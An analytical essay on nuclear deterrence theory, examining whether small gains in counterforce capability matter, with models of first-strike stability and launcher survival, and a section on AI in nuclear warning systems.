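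The evidence of vulnerability is weakest for the forces that matter most. In *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that the 2017 article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. They said this cast doubt on whether the United States faced a new era of counterforce. Lieber and Press had based their case on the more general claim that no means of delivery is inherently secure, and had pointed out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Ludvik observes that secrecy forces them to rely on old Soviet examples, which show how vulnerable submarines once were but not how vulnerable they are now. He adds that their analysis of mobile missiles covers North Korea's roads, and that they concede in a footnote that the results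 do not carry over directly to Russia or China. Lieber and Press expect the strongest states to keep survivable forces, so their thesis could be right even if nobody can find an American submarine. But in that case it gives no reason to expect mutual vulnerability between the largest powers to end soon.

### Losing fewer cities

The argument from technology matters for war and peace only if an attacker can destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. Under the separate argument for damage limitation, smaller improvements in first-strike capability are valuable too, because losing twenty cities is better than losing forty, and losing two is better still. This argument applies even if the attacker can't come close to a disarming strike.

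Glaser and Fetter (2016) concluded that the United States should not try to limit damage from a Chinese attack, but they state part of the case for doing so more clearly than most of its supporters do. They separate two decisions a leader might face. In the first, she is considering an action that might provoke a nuclear attack, and she can avoid the risk by doing nothing. The prospect of losing a single city will probably stop her. In the second, she already believes a massive attack may be on its way. She can wait and possibly suffer the full attack, or strike first, which would make retaliation certain but smaller. Here the difference between losing ten cities and losing a hundred might matter a great deal.

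A capability that would save lives in a nuclear war may not give a president more freedom to act. In a 1968 document, the U.S. secretary of defense confused these two benefits. He wrote that if the United States could reduce its own deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviet Union would "lose their deterrent." Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths that he wouldn't do at the risk of 120 million. The answer is probably nothing, even though a war that killed 120 million Americans would be far worse than one that killed 10 million.

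Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, replied to Glaser and Fetter in an exchange of letters with Green, Long and colleagues (2017). He accepts that the United States can't take away China's ability to retaliate, but thinks every reduction in damage has value, because any president would want to save as many people as possible. He therefore thinks it wrong to look for a threshold below which damage limitation starts to count. He also claims that the side that would suffer less in a war is more willing to run risks, even when both sides can retaliate, and cites his own statistical work on past crises in support. He proposed that Washington accept China's second strike while keeping a larger arsenal and some ability to limit damage. In his view China's leaders wanted only a secure retaliatory force, and his Chinese contacts had received the proposal warmly. China's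 stockpile has since grown to about 620 warheads. That may mean its leaders wanted more than Kroenig thought, or that they did not consider their force secure while the United States was trying to limit the damage it could do.

Glaser and Fetter deny that every reduction in damage is worth having. If the country is already in ruins, the additional survivors may face hunger and disease with no functioning state. Saving them would still have value, but less than saving lives in a country that still works. An ability to limit damage might also cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade, money that has other uses, and it would help only in a very unlikely war. Glaser and Fetter also define mutual assured destruction as existing only when neither side can limit damage in a meaningful way, so they argue that Kroenig can't rely on the theory's account of crises while assuming that one side can.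 Kroenig could answer that the disagreement is then just about how much damage limitation counts as "meaningful."

### How much damage is too much

Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, set the best-known threshold for assured destruction at 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. The figures mostly marked the point at which more warheads would add little damage, because the first ones would already have destroyed the largest cities. They did not come from a study of what Soviet leaders could bear. The calculations also left out fire. Later studies that included it found that about 40 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 percent of the American population.

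Glaser and Fetter use a range from ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities to 40 equivalent megatons. Ten such warheads on the ten largest American cities would end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output. A warhead of *Y* megatons counts as *Y* to the power 2/3 equivalent megatons, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. A 300-kiloton warhead therefore counts as about 0.45.

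In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities. Glaser and Fetter estimate that an American first strike would almost certainly leave no more than two of the roughly 20 in silos. It would probably miss the 25 on mobile launchers if China had dispersed them during the crisis and could still send them orders. If 80 percent of those worked, 20 warheads would head for the United States. American interceptors might stop half of them if China used no decoys, but few if it did. The United States could therefore keep the damage well below the upper threshold but not below the lower one.

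They expected even this advantage to disappear. The forecast at the time was about 100 mobile missiles by 2030, which would deliver

100 × 0.45 × 0.8 = 36

equivalent megatons, close to the upper threshold. China has passed that forecast early, with the roughly 130 mobile launchers that Kristensen and Korda count. If all of them carried such a missile and could reach American cities, the same sum gives about 47. A later article, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, makes a similar judgement about both China and Russia, and recommends that the United States stop aiming at their nuclear forces, command systems and leaders.

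Brendan Green and Austin Long think such calculations stop too early, because Glaser and Fetter list Chinese countermeasures, such as decoys and hidden launchers, as though the United States would not respond. Green and Long reply that sensors might tell a real launcher from a decoy, and that an attacker can find and bomb the entrances to tunnels that hide launchers. A force that survives the first days of a war may also wear down, as its crews tire and break radio silence. They think China's leaders may fear a rebellious officer more than an American attack, and so refuse to let commanders launch on their own authority. The Soviet Union also protected its forces less well than it could have.

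Glaser and Fetter accept that the competition would go on and that some new technologies favour the attacker. But China is richer and technically more capable than the Soviet Union was, and they call it wishful thinking to assume it won't use those advantages. China's mobile force has grown since 2015, which supports their argument as far as numbers go. That growth is weaker evidence about the habits Green and Long had in mind, such as radio discipline and who may give the order to fire.

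### Threats on behalf of allies

Damage limitation should help most with making American threats on behalf of others believable, a problem Washington faced in Cold War Europe. A president who expected to lose fewer American cities might be easier to believe when promising to defend Tokyo or Taipei.

Green and Long argue that even an unreliable capability could have this effect. They imagine China losing a conventional war and considering a few nuclear strikes to force the United States to stop. If the two sides then traded strikes, the exchange would continue only as long as both could accept the risk that it might end in all-out war. In such a war, the American president would have some chance of saving much of the country, while the Chinese leader would have none. For the capability to have this effect, China would therefore only need to believe that the United States, in desperation, would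 be more willing to take that risk.

Glaser and Fetter agree with the logic but dispute the size of the effect. A country that still expects to lose twenty cities will not take risks much more readily than one that expects to lose forty. Being able to limit damage also adds little where other things already deter an attack. Japan is an island that China would find very hard to invade, and a Chinese attack would probably hit American forces too, so the American promise to defend Japan is already credible. The exception is Taiwan, where China's conventional forces have become a serious threat. But China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, and Glaser and Fetter judge that a modest ability to limit damage would not offset that.

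Green and Long reply that a strong conventional defence is least relevant in the crises that matter. If it were enough to deter China, there would be no crisis. If a crisis happens anyway, China cares enough to run great risks, and nuclear threats may be all that is left to deter it. This is a reasonable point about which crises to study, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Glaser and Fetter think such crises are extremely unlikely except over Taiwan.

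The two pairs also disagree about whether trying to limit damage would make nuclear war more likely. Glaser and Fetter believe it would, both by straining relations and by giving each side reasons to use nuclear weapons early. Green and Long see a contradiction, and ask why the fear of losing its missiles would drive China to launch a limited nuclear attack if American retaliation already deters it from doing so. Glaser and Fetter reply that the threat of retaliation can work in most crises but fail in the worst ones, when a vulnerable force gives China a reason to act sooner.

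How much extra risk would be worth accepting depends on how much damage the capability prevents. Let *p* be the probability of an all-out war and *L* the loss it would cause. A capability that reduces the loss to *L*′ but raises the probability to *p*′ lowers the expected loss only if

*p*′ / *p* < *L* / *L*′.

A first-strike capability that halves the loss from a nuclear war is worth having as long as it less than doubles the chance of war. If it reduces the loss by only a tenth, an increase of about 11 percent in the chance of war cancels the gain. For Kroenig, losing twenty cities instead of forty comes close to halving the loss. Glaser and Fetter consider a country that has lost twenty cities to be ruined already, so for them the same cut might reduce the loss by only a tenth. A small increase in the risk of war would then make the capability harmful.

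## The view that small gains raise the risk of war without disarming anyone

A better first-strike capability could make war more likely even when neither side can disarm the other. One explanation is that governments may attack because they fear being attacked, and an opponent's progress gives them more to fear. Pursuing the ability to launch a disarming strike could therefore be dangerous even if Waltz and Jervis are right that it is out of reach.

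### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would rather the burglar left quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Two nuclear powers could be in the same position if attacking by surprise gave either an advantage, even if both preferred peace to a successful attack.

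Schelling wanted to know whether such suspicions could build on each other until two rational governments went to war. He gave each side a score of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. He then assumed some chance that each side would attack through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. If that chance is 20 percent for each, holding back scores an average of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If it is 80 percent, holding back scores an average of 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

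The change comes abruptly at 50 percent. Below that point, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the risk. Above it, war is certain. This counts against the view that every small gain makes war a little more likely, because most small gains would not push the two sides past the threshold. But a gain can also change the threshold. If better weapons raised the value of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.7, and made suffering one worse by the same amount, the threshold would fall from 50 percent to 30, and two governments that had held back at 40 percent would both attack.

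A state's own first-strike capability can also harm it. Suppose one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking for no good reason and the other only 20 percent. The steadier side attacks in self-defence, its rival anticipates this and attacks too, and both receive a payoff of 0. If the steadier side could not attack by surprise, it would have no reason to attack, and its payoff would be about 0.08. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should visibly reduce its ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its rival's warning system.

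He did find one way for the danger to rise gradually. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and for a given amount of money, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will want its forces to respond on less evidence. That makes a mistaken attack on its rival more likely, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. If the two sides are alike, both might do better without warning systems. A rival on high alert is also harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would leave the attacker worse off, which limits this process somewhat.

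### A threshold for striking first

A simpler model gives a sense of how much a particular gain might matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that striking first would cost a state *S*, mostly through retaliation, and that suffering a first strike would cost it *R*. Waiting costs nothing unless the rival attacks. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected cost of waiting is *q* × *R*, and striking first looks better once

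*q* > *S* / *R*.

If *R* is 100 and *S* is 90, the state must think an attack more than 90 percent likely before it prefers to strike first. If better sensors and missiles reduce *S* to 50, that threshold falls to 50 percent, even though the state still can't disarm its rival. If it expects no attack, it would lose 50 by starting a war and nothing by keeping the peace, so the gain matters only once it seriously fears an attack.

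A smaller gain moves the threshold less. Cutting *S* from 90 to 85 lowers the threshold from 90 to 85 percent, which would change a leader's decision only if her estimate of the danger fell between those figures. *S* also depends on how leaders judge damage, so proponents of the nuclear revolution can answer this model as they answer claims about resolve, by arguing that halving the number of surviving warheads hardly reduces *S*. That answer is weaker here because Glaser and Fetter accept that the difference might matter to a leader who already expects a massive attack.

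Decades earlier, the RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg had used the same threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the "critical risk" and asked how a new weapon would change it for both sides. His example was a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to American retaliation but much more to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have more to lose by waiting, so they would need less evidence of a coming attack before preferring to strike first. They could also see that the United States had more to gain by striking first, so their estimate of *q* might rise as their threshold fell.

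In the illustration, one side's gain might raise the other side's *R* from 100 to 120 and leave its *S* at 90. The other side's threshold would then fall from 90 percent to 75 percent, even though it had acquired no new weapons. Ellsberg preferred submarines, bombers on airborne alert, and hardened or mobile missiles. These make a Soviet first strike less rewarding without doing much to improve an American one.

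Ellsberg also allowed for Wohlstetter's point that a government facing defeat or revolt pays a price for waiting even if no nuclear attack comes. Call that price *W*. The threshold becomes

(*S* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

With *S* at 50, *R* at 100 and *W* at 20, it falls from 50 percent to 37.5. A capability that looked harmless in peacetime could therefore become dangerous during a losing war, when fear of attack would also be greatest.

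### Measuring first-strike stability

Near the end of the Cold War, Glenn Kent and other RAND analysts used this kind of comparison to judge real forces. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) argued that deterrence was too easy a test. Kent and his coauthors instead asked whether, in a crisis, either superpower would think the other had a motive to strike first, and compared how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited.

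Kent and Thaler developed the comparison into an index in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). In outline, they divided each side's cost of going first by its cost of going second and multiplied the two ratios. A result close to 1 means neither side gains much by going first. With the invented numbers above, two sides that each have an *S* of 90 and an *R* of 100 would score 0.81. If one side then cut its *S* to 50 and raised its rival's *R* to 120, the score would fall to about 0.38.

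A single score may not show which side has the stronger motive. Two states with ratios of 0.6 score 0.36, and so do a state with 0.9 and a state with 0.4, but in the second pair one government would strike first at a much lower level of fear. The index also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, because it measures how much fear a pair of states could tolerate before one of them attacked and gives little indication of how afraid they are.

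Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988, and Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, called first-strike stability robust, though they thought nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. Both superpowers had by then spent decades making their missiles more accurate. If small gains in counterforce were enough to make the balance dangerous, these calculations should have shown some sign of it. Kent and colleagues also warned in the 1988 study that cutting the number of weapons alone might reduce stability, because weapon types and basing mattered more than totals.

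### Pre-emption and preventive war

Schelling's burglar and the *S* / *R* model are both about pre-emption, which means attacking because an enemy attack seems imminent. In a preventive war, the attacker thinks the balance is moving against it and would rather fight now than later, even if nobody plans to attack this year. Convincing evidence that the rival's forces are not preparing to fire would remove the motive for pre-emption but might not remove the motive for preventive war.

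A series of small gains can encourage either side to start a preventive war. The state falling behind may fear that in ten years it will be unable to resist threats. The state that is ahead may see a window of vulnerability, a period before its rival has countered its new capability, and know that the window will close. One gain of a few percentage points would hardly matter to either government, but both may react to where they think the trend is going.

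The same arithmetic applies over a longer period. Suppose a state would lose 60 by attacking today, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will attack within twenty years, when it would lose 100. The expected loss from waiting is 50, so the state waits. If the rival's progress would raise the later loss to 130, the expected loss from waiting rises to 65, and attacking today looks better. But a government with twenty years ahead of it can build more weapons, hide the ones it has, find allies or negotiate, and any of these is likely to do less damage than a nuclear war. It would have fewer of these options if it expected the balance to shift very quickly, as some people think AI will cause it to. An estimate of the chance of war over twenty years is also close to a guess, and a poor reason to accept a certain loss today. This may help explain the restraint that Ludvik found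 in stronger states facing small nuclear powers.

### What a frightened defender does

A government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike will probably change how it operates its nuclear forces long before it considers attacking. Those changes may protect its weapons but also make war more likely.

In a crisis, a state that fears a first strike can send its mobile launchers and submarines out of their bases. This makes them harder to destroy, but a rival watching by satellite may think they are preparing to fire. Moving them also puts more nuclear weapons on the roads, where accidents and theft are harder to prevent than in a guarded depot. A state that normally stores its warheads apart from its launchers also gives up that safeguard when tension is highest.

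Launch on warning protects missiles that can't move, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. If an attacker's better accuracy leads the defender to plan on launching its silo missiles before the warheads land, the attacker loses much of the advantage it paid for, because its warheads would hit empty silos, and both sides face a greater risk of war by mistake.

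A government that fears for its leaders or communications can give others the authority to launch nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter for this purpose, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in place. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Such an arrangement gives an enemy less reason to kill the leadership, but it also means that a few officers, cut off and perhaps misinformed, could start or widen a nuclear war.

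Building more weapons is expensive, as China is finding, but it may be the least dangerous response. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 missiles to survive, facing an attacker whose missiles each have a 50 percent chance of destroying one of them. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. At higher numbers a small lead matters less, and neither side needs to panic if it falls a little behind. Schelling called this a greatly simplified view and did not regard it as a strong argument for arms races. Building more works best if the new missiles are hard to hit and carry one warhead each. A silo-based missile with ten warheads adds more to its owner's first strike than to its ability to retaliate. A larger arsenal also means more weapons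 to guard and maintain, which increases the chance of an accident.

Even a very small yearly risk adds up. If a change of posture created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a war that nobody intended, the chance over fifty years would be almost 5 percent. If the chance of nuclear war from all other causes was also one in a thousand a year, the new posture would double the total risk. That would cancel the benefit of a counterforce programme that had halved the damage from any war. The attacker would have caused this increase unintentionally and would share the consequences.

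### Automation and the insecure state

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn gave an early statement of this view as it applies to AI in a RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). They argued that the effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what rivals believed AI could do as on what it could actually do. A government that expected AI to find its mobile launchers might adopt a riskier posture even if the technology would never have worked. Calculating how many weapons would survive a strike therefore could not rule out the danger.

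Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. A less confident state has more reason to accept an unreliable system if it offers faster reactions or longer patrols. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. One country's better sensors could make another less sure of its second strike and so lead it to automate its warning system, even if neither intended to attack.

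A warning algorithm would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones. Its operators might also trust it too much. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always right. An officer in Petrov's position might be less willing to overrule a machine with an excellent record.

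Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest early on, when people overestimate a new technology. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have recognised a false alarm. He also gives reasons to doubt that AI will make war more likely. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Armed forces want weapons that work, and dislike giving up control of them. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz fears that the least secure states, above all those worried about losing their leaders in a very fast attack, may be the least willing to make such promises.

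Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence, since nuclear-armed states have only begun to integrate AI. His main example is Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, while the United States decided to keep people on board its new B-21 bomber. He suggests that Russia may rely more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker. But Russia has a large and varied arsenal, so its second strike is not obviously fragile. Its interest in uncrewed systems may also have another explanation that Horowitz suggests, which is that authoritarian leaders often distrust their own officers and machines would let them depend on fewer people.

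### How often fear starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that fear of an imminent attack has rarely led states to start wars. By his count, only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Other motives were present even in these. Reiter thought that leaders held back partly because looking like the aggressor would do them political damage. In October 1973, for example, the Israeli government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours, but chose not to strike first, partly because it wanted to keep American support.

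Reiter's figures are a share of wars, so they don't measure how often a crisis with strong pressure to go first ends in war. None of the three cases was a nuclear war. A state that waits in a conventional war can usually recover from the first blow, but one that waits in a nuclear crisis might not. However, launching a mistaken attack would also do far more harm to a state in a nuclear crisis, which should make its leaders more patient.

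The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that the nuclear revolution does hold. The United States had many more long-range nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. When Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, the general who would have directed the attack told him that it would destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. The Soviet long-range force was small and vulnerable, which in the *S* / *R* model is a reason to use it early, but Soviet leaders did not use it and, like Kennedy, looked for a way out of the crisis.

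A leader in the *S* / *R* model can only attack or wait, and nothing she does while waiting changes the chance that her rival will attack. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) use a bargaining game to show that one side's aggression encourages the other's if conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive does better to be less aggressive itself. Nuclear war is extremely destructive, so their result favours restraint as long as giving way could still prevent an attack. The *S* / *R* model fits only the rarer situation in which a leader has concluded that giving way could not prevent one.

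The case for deliberate pre-emption is therefore weak, at least for gains that leave the rival able to retaliate. Reiter's count and Kennedy's caution are much weaker evidence about false alarms, when leaders who want peace may have to decide within minutes on bad information. No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch. It is also hard to know how much of this danger comes from small gains. The United States and the Soviet Union might have kept missiles ready to launch on warning even if accuracy had stopped improving, because each faced thousands of the other's warheads.

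## How many weapons survive as the attacker improves

The value of a small gain in first-strike capability depends on how much the attacker can already destroy. Being able to destroy 81 percent of a rival's launchers instead of 80 does almost nothing to help the attacker escape retaliation, but being able to destroy all of them instead of 99 percent may help a great deal.

Suppose the defender has *N* launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying any one of them. This chance is the kill probability. It covers everything that has to go right for the attacker, from finding the launcher to hitting it in time. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that the fate of one launcher tells us nothing about the fate of the next. The average number of survivors is then

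*N* × (1 − *p*),

and the chance that no launcher survives is

*p*^*N*.

For a defender with 100 launchers, the results are as follows.

| Kill probability | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that fewer than ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 0.85 | 15 | under 0.001% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | nearly 100% |
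| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | nearly 100% |

The average number of surviving launchers falls by one for each percentage point added to the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of escaping retaliation altogether hardly changes at first and then rises very fast. Improving from 0.90 to 0.95 reduces the average retaliation by five warheads but still leaves the attacker with less than a 1 percent chance of total escape. Improving from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the average by less than one warhead but raises the chance of total escape from 37 percent to 90 percent.

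This happens because the attacker escapes retaliation only by destroying all hundred weapons. When the kill probability *p* is close to 1, the chance of doing so is roughly *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of survivors and *e* is about 2.72. The attacker needs a kill probability of 0.993, which leaves an average of about 0.7 survivors, just to have even odds. A leader who had to be 99 percent sure of destroying every weapon, like the president in the earlier example who would rather give way than lose several cities, would need a kill probability of about 0.9999.

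Proponents of the nuclear revolution are therefore on safe ground about total escape while the attacker is at 0.90 or even 0.95. Their critics are right that progress can suddenly matter, but only for an attacker that has come very close to perfection. (Whether it is worth halving the number of survivors for its own sake is the separate question on which Glaser and Fetter disagreed with Kroenig.)

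The defender can respond by adding launchers. With 200 instead of 100 and a kill probability of 0.99, the chance that none survives drops from 37 percent to 13. The attacker would have to raise its kill probability to 0.995 to get back to 37 percent. In general, doubling the number of launchers cancels a halving of the attacker's failure rate, so adding launchers is a practical response to modest improvements. It would be ruinously expensive after a breakthrough. If the attacker went from 0.99 to 0.999, its failure rate would fall tenfold, and a defender with 100 launchers would need 1,000 to keep the chance that none survives at 37 percent.

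The attacker's chance of destroying every warhead also depends on how the defender spreads them across launchers. At a kill probability of 0.90 per launcher, an average of ten warheads survive whether the defender has a hundred launchers with one warhead each or ten launchers with ten each. But the attacker's chance of destroying everything is 0.003 percent against the hundred launchers and 35 percent against the ten.

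These calculations assume that the attacker knows the number of launchers. If its list omits one, that launcher will almost certainly survive, so the attacker can't count on escaping retaliation entirely, however good its weapons are. An attacker that is only 90 percent sure its list is complete can be at most about 90 percent sure of destroying every launcher. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, writes that China protected its fixed-site missiles by keeping their number secret. He thought that better American intelligence was eroding this protection and that China could deploy mobile missiles to compensate.

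### When failures come together

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these calculations. Launchers of the same type hide in the same ways, and the attacker looks for them with the same satellites and software. The attacker will probably find nearly all of them if this method works, but may miss many at once if the defender has found a way to fool it.

Suppose the attacker's tracking has a 90 percent chance of working. The probability of destroying any given launcher is 0.999 if the tracking works and 0.5 if it fails, so the average is about 0.95. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with that average would have about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers. Here the chance is about 81 percent, because nine times out of ten the kill probability is 0.999 for every launcher.

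A defender that looked only at the average would badly underestimate the danger, because it would expect about five launchers to survive when the most likely result is that none do. But the attacker also faces a 10 percent chance that its tracking will fail and about 50 launchers will survive, and a roughly 9 percent chance that the tracking will work but one or two launchers will survive anyway. Few leaders would start a nuclear war at those odds if they had any tolerable alternative.

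This attacker would gain more from more reliable tracking than from better weapons. Raising the kill probability when tracking works from 0.999 to 0.9999 would increase the chance of total escape from 81 percent to 89 percent, and even perfect weapons could not raise it above 90 percent. If the kill probability stayed at 0.999 but tracking worked 99 percent of the time, the chance of total escape would be about 90 percent, and the chance of facing 50 survivors would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

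The defender's best response changes too. Doubling its force to 200 launchers of the same type would reduce the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher only from 81 percent to 74 percent. The defender could do slightly better without building any more launchers, by dividing the original 100 into two groups that the attacker must track by unrelated methods. If each method works nine times in ten, the attacker's chance falls to 73 percent with two groups and 59 percent with four. This calculation supports keeping a mix of silos, mobile launchers and submarines, but the benefit depends on the tracking methods being unrelated. A single intelligence breakthrough, such as access to the defender's communications, might expose several groups at once.

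Li's study of China's mobile missiles is close to a real case. He assumed that China had about twenty DF-31 missiles, which travel by road, and no effective early warning. Even with assumptions chosen to favour China, he concluded that the United States could destroy all twenty if it knew where they were when the attack began. But he doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could keep track of them if China took fairly simple countermeasures. The chance of destroying the whole force therefore depended on whether the tracking worked, and Li thought neither government could be completely confident of the outcome.

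Shared errors also affect attacks on silos, whose locations are known. In the early 1980s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union could destroy most of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis 1983) showed that this belief depended heavily on an idealised calculation. In that calculation, each Soviet warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo. With two warheads aimed at each silo, the chance rose to 86 percent, which would leave about 140 missiles. When Bunn and Tsipis assumed that one in four Soviet missiles would fail, the chance with two warheads fell to 72 percent, leaving 280 missiles.

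Bunn and Tsipis then considered errors that many warheads would have in common. Errors that vary at random from one warhead to the next largely average out in an attack with 2,000 warheads, so the result will be very close to the average. An error that all the warheads share does not average out, which makes an extreme result quite possible. A second warhead also adds much less than the calculation implies if it misses for the same reason as the first. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half the force. The same Soviet arsenal might leave 140 missiles or about 500, depending on how the analyst treated the errors.

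They thought that anyone planning such an attack would have to ask, "What is the worst plausible outcome?" American analysts usually asked instead what would happen if nearly everything went right for the Soviet Union, which was sensible for a defender. The two sides therefore estimate the same attack differently, and a small technical gain may alarm the defender long before it tempts the attacker.

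Testing can give an attacker only limited confidence. At the time, a new American intercontinental missile had 25 to 30 flight tests in its early deployment and another five to ten each year. A missile that failed one time in twenty would still have a 21 percent chance of passing thirty tests in a row. An attacker that wanted 95 percent confidence that a missile's failure rate was below one in a hundred would need about 300 tests without a failure, and about 3,000 for one in a thousand. Even these tests would not show whether the attacker could find hidden launchers in wartime. The gains that do most for total escape, those above 0.99, are therefore the hardest for an attacker to verify. A leader might still believe in them, and that belief could lead to war just as easily if it were mistaken.

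### How many survivors are enough

An attacker needs total escape only if a single surviving warhead would do unacceptable damage. If it would take ten, the relevant figure is the chance that fewer than ten launchers survive, shown in the last column of the table. That chance rises from 6 percent to 97 percent as the probability of destroying each launcher rises from 0.85 to 0.95, a range in which the chance of total escape hardly changes. Above 0.95, further improvement makes total escape much more likely but adds almost nothing for an attacker that is prepared to lose nine cities.

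In the tracking example, shared failures make the attacker much more likely to destroy every launcher but somewhat less likely to leave fewer than ten surviving. The chance that fewer than ten survive is 90 percent, compared with about 97 percent if the launchers' outcomes were independent.

McNamara set his threshold far higher than ten warheads. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2020), he advised President Kennedy against "minimum deterrence" based on missile submarines. A Pentagon statement from the 1960s, also in the National Security Archive, defines assured destruction as the ability to destroy both the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" after absorbing a well-executed surprise attack.

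The figures used to define this aim varied. Another Pentagon paper in the National Security Archive suggests that destroying the Soviet Union as a national society would mean killing 55 million people and eliminating more than two-thirds of its industrial capacity. The better-known standard described earlier required destroying only half of Soviet industry. Nothing suggests that Soviet leaders had become easier to deter between the two versions. McNamara repeated such figures in his yearly statements to Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, so they were public.

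The better-known standard, McNamara's, came to 200 surviving one-megaton warheads. A force of 100 launchers with one such warhead each could not meet it even if nobody attacked, but a force of 1,000 could. For the larger force, the chance that fewer than 200 warheads survive would be about 6 percent at a kill probability of 0.78 and about 94 percent at 0.82. A gain of four percentage points would therefore make the defender very likely to miss the standard, even though the attacker would still have virtually no chance of escaping retaliation.

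This sudden change is partly an artifact of combining a sharp threshold with the assumption that each weapon's survival is independent, which makes the number of survivors very predictable in a large force. No Soviet leader would have considered 199 warheads acceptable and 200 unacceptable. But the example does explain why a government that sizes its forces by a high standard may react strongly to small gains while one with a low standard ignores them. McNamara also had more than one kind of weapon to rely on. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles and planning for 31 submarines with the new Poseidon missile.

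The threshold can also depend on what the defender plans to do with its survivors. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, considers three equal nuclear powers, each of which wants to be able to devastate the other two. Let *f* be the share of a state's warheads that its rivals cannot target, and let *D* be the number it needs to do unacceptable damage to both of them. If it plans to use its survivors only for that purpose, it is secure as long as *f* is at least *D* / *N*. But it may also want to aim at its rivals' vulnerable weapons, which leaves fewer warheads for retaliation. If each warhead used in this way destroys *c* of the rivals' warheads on average, and one rival has already fired its vulnerable missiles, the condition becomes

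*f* − (1 − *f*) / *c* ≥ *D* / *N*.

Suppose a state needs a third of its warheads to inflict unacceptable damage. If it has no counterforce plans, a third of its warheads must be out of the attacker's reach. Counterforce plans raise that share to 56 percent if each attacking warhead destroys two others, and to nearly 80 percent if it takes two warheads to destroy one. A state's counterforce plans may therefore account for part of its sensitivity to its rivals' progress, because they use up the margin that would otherwise protect it.

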